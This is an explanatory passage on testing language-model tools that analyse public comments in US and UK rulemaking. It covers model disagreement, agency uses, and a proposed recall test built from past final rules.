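The choice of model can also change what officials learn from the comments. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 1,260 comments on a proposed American rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. They checked the models against 150 comments they had labelled themselves. On average, the models correctly identified whether the writer supported or opposed the rule 93% to 96% of the time. From these scores alone, a tester would have concluded that any of the four models was good enough.

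The researchers also asked the models to name each comment's main argument in a word or two. The average number of different themes ranged from 137 to 237, depending on the model. All four models chose the same theme for only 18 comments, or 1.4%, even after software grouped labels that meant roughly the same thing.

That figure exaggerates the disagreement, because many comments make several points and the models had to pick one. One convenience store worker complained about both the burden on small shops and food going to waste. GPT-5.4 chose the first and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the second, and neither was wrong.

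A second test is fairer, because the models had to choose from 17 categories that experts had written. All four agreed on the theme of 30% of the comments. Their accuracy on themes ranged from 41% for Mistral Medium to 70% for Gemini, although all of them got the writer's position right more than 90% of the time. The reference labels are one reading of 150 comments, so some "errors" are differences of opinion. But the gap between the best and worst models is too big to be sampling error, and testing only for support or opposition would not have revealed it.

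The researchers also had a person label 40 of the comments blind and then look at the models' labels. The annotator changed 21 labels, 12 of them to an interpretation that one of the models had already given. This result is consistent with anchoring, but there was only one annotator, and the researchers deliberately included many disputed comments in the sample.

Najera and colleagues recommend running several models and having a person review the comments on which the models disagree. This uses reviewers' time well but, like a panel of model judges, it misses errors that all the models share.

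### What American agencies use

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, count at least seven federal agencies that report using AI to help analyse comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a generative tool for this, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that agencies also report developing tools to sort comments into categories. Experts at a panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) said that federal employees had used AI for years in developing regulations, and Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania gave comment analysis as an example.

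Two earlier projects tried the idea in 2024. The Office of Head Start, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, ran a pilot that used language models on comments about a proposed rule, and published its lessons. Najera and colleagues describe its approach as centred on human review. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested AI tools on comments about federal environmental reviews. Spangher and colleagues cite both projects as examples of how agencies use AI, not as evidence of the tools' accuracy.

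The public can learn very little about a tool's accuracy from an inventory entry. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists a tool, not yet in use, that would process comments and identify "substantive material". As the National Law Review describes it, the entry gives the tool's purpose but not how much substantive material it misses. The British evaluations have real weaknesses, but outsiders can find them from the published figures.

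### How a tool can rank themes well and miss a crucial comment

The Incubator for AI argues that officials care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts. Consult does well by that standard. In the benefits consultation, checking the themes it had assigned to responses changed each theme's rank by an average of half a place.

Rankings can stay the same despite many errors, because the errors can cancel out. On one Scottish question, Consult marked a theme in 61 responses. Reviewers removed it from 13 of them, about one in five, and added it to 14 others, so the total rose by only one, to 62.

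Comparing rankings also doesn't show whether a tool catches rare points. The benefits evaluation left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, because a small change in the count could move such a theme several places in the ranking. This exclusion is sensible for comparing rankings, but the result would have been just as good if Consult had missed every unusual argument.

CAT looks for rare themes, which the Department for Transport calls "golden insights". In the live pilots, its original list contained 90% of the 749 themes in the final list. This is limited evidence that CAT found the rare themes, because reviewers made the final list by editing CAT's, and for large consultations they read only a sample of the responses. In the Department's example, reading 120 of 5,000 responses gives 95% confidence of seeing all 15 main themes, provided that each appears in at least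 5% of responses. A point made by only one person has a 2.4% chance (120 ÷ 5,000) of appearing in that sample. Reviewers could judge the rare points that CAT showed them, but they had little chance of noticing the ones it had missed.

The Department makes a fair case for tolerating some errors in the counts. People choose whether to respond, so the share who mention a theme doesn't measure public opinion, and a consultation is valuable mostly for the arguments people make. But that is also a strong reason to test whether the tool misses any of those arguments.

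Overlooking a single public comment can have serious consequences for an American agency. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) explains that courts can review whether an agency arbitrarily disregarded the comments. One engineer's letter showing that the agency used the wrong emissions data may matter more in court than 50,000 copies of a form letter.

### Building a test from past final rules

A finished rulemaking contains most of what a test for missed comments needs, because the agency has already written down which points it answered. The test could go as follows:

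1. Pick several finished rules, preferably ones published after the model's release.
2. List the separate points that the agency answered, and find the comments that raised each one.
3. Have a lawyer who hasn't seen the tool's output decide which of those points the agency was obliged to answer.
4. Rebuild the pile of comments as it stood when the comment period closed, including attachments and form letters.
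5. Give the tool the proposed rule and the comments, and ask it to flag every comment that raises a significant point.
6. Count the points for which the tool flagged at least one comment, and record what share of all comments it flagged. A tool that flags everything will miss nothing and save no time.

#### Linking answers to comments

The second step is the hardest, because agencies often write "several commenters argued" without naming anyone. But the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) cited individual comments in its 2017 rulemaking on internet regulation, and Cassandra Handan-Nader used those citations to identify about 1,200 links between comments and answers. Spangher and colleagues built software that finds such links from the text, and it recovered 88% of them.

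The software is part of DOCKET, a public dataset of 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026. The dataset contains about 206,000 links between agencies' answers and the comments, which testers can use as a starting point. Human checkers agreed with about 95% of the labels they sampled from different steps of the process.

However, the 88% comes from one unusual case, and matching quality varies between agencies. One stage of the software had an F1 of 0.73 to 0.81 for four agencies and below 0.1 for six others, including the Food and Drug Administration. Those six had only 1 to 25 true matches to test on, so their low scores are unreliable. A language model then checks the likely pairs, but the pairs that the earlier stages discarded never reach it.

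The missing 12% could also make the test too easy. Comments that the software fails to link may be long, oddly worded or indirect, and the tool being tested may handle them badly for the same reasons. If the agency can't find the source of an answer in DOCKET, a person should search for it.

Testers should rely on the agency's written answers and not assume that a comment caused every change in a rule. Fan and Yao matched comments to specific obligations in EPA rules, and their matches agreed with blind human labels at a kappa of 0.82. Most of the obligations that changed between the proposed and final rules were ones that no commenter in their sample had addressed.

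#### Deciding which points count

Agencies answer many minor points, so an answered comment isn't always significant. In DOCKET, between 27% and 87% of groups of similar comments received an answer, depending on the agency. The safest examples of significant comments are those that changed the rule. DOCKET labels the comments whose wording the agency adopted, and human checkers confirmed 80% of the labels they reviewed.

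The agency may also have overlooked a significant comment. The final rule would then not answer it, just as records of past fraud cases omit frauds that nobody discovered. A tester can add points that a court later said the agency had wrongly ignored, and can ask experts to read a random sample of the unanswered comments. Without these additions, the test shows only whether the tool would find what the agency's staff found.

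#### Attachments and form letters

Many important comments are in attachments rather than the comment box. Of the 786,197 EPA comments that Fan and Yao collected, 56.8% consisted only of an attachment, and organisations often submit their arguments as PDFs. Fan and Yao extracted text from 92% of a sample of attachments. If the tool can't read a file and doesn't pass it to a person, the test should count any significant point in it as missed.

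DOCKET groups near-identical comments, such as form letters, and extracts the arguments from representative ones. The largest group has about 98,000 comments. Grouping saves a great deal of work, but a sender may add a paragraph of new evidence to a form letter. If software treats that letter as another copy, nobody reads the new paragraph. The test should include some of these altered letters.

#### Scoring the result

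A tool's score can depend on whether it is counted by comment or by point. Suppose past final rules answered 120 significant points. Eighty of them came up in a total of 9,000 comments, and the other 40 came up in one comment each. If the tool flags all 9,000 comments and 28 of the 40 single ones, it catches 99.9% of the comments but 90% of the points.

| What the tester counts | Found | Recall |
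|---|---|---|
| Comments | 9,028 of 9,040 | 99.9% |
| Points | 108 of 120 | 90% |
| Points that only one comment raised | 28 of 40 | 70% |

The last row matters most because staff would have found the popular points anyway. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from 55% to 82%. As with the council's gas leaks, an agency would need to test the tool on 59 such points with no misses to claim "under 5% missed", and on more if many come from the same rule. One rulemaking will rarely have that many, so agencies with similar work could pool their cases.

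An agency with few suitable rules can also plant comments. Somebody who knows the subject writes a few letters, each with a serious point that nobody else raised, and hides them among the comments on an old proposal. A tool that misses several of them isn't ready to read comments on its own. Planted letters are likely to be clearer than real ones, where the crucial sentence may be on page 40 of an attachment, so even a tool that finds them all still needs to pass the test on real comments.
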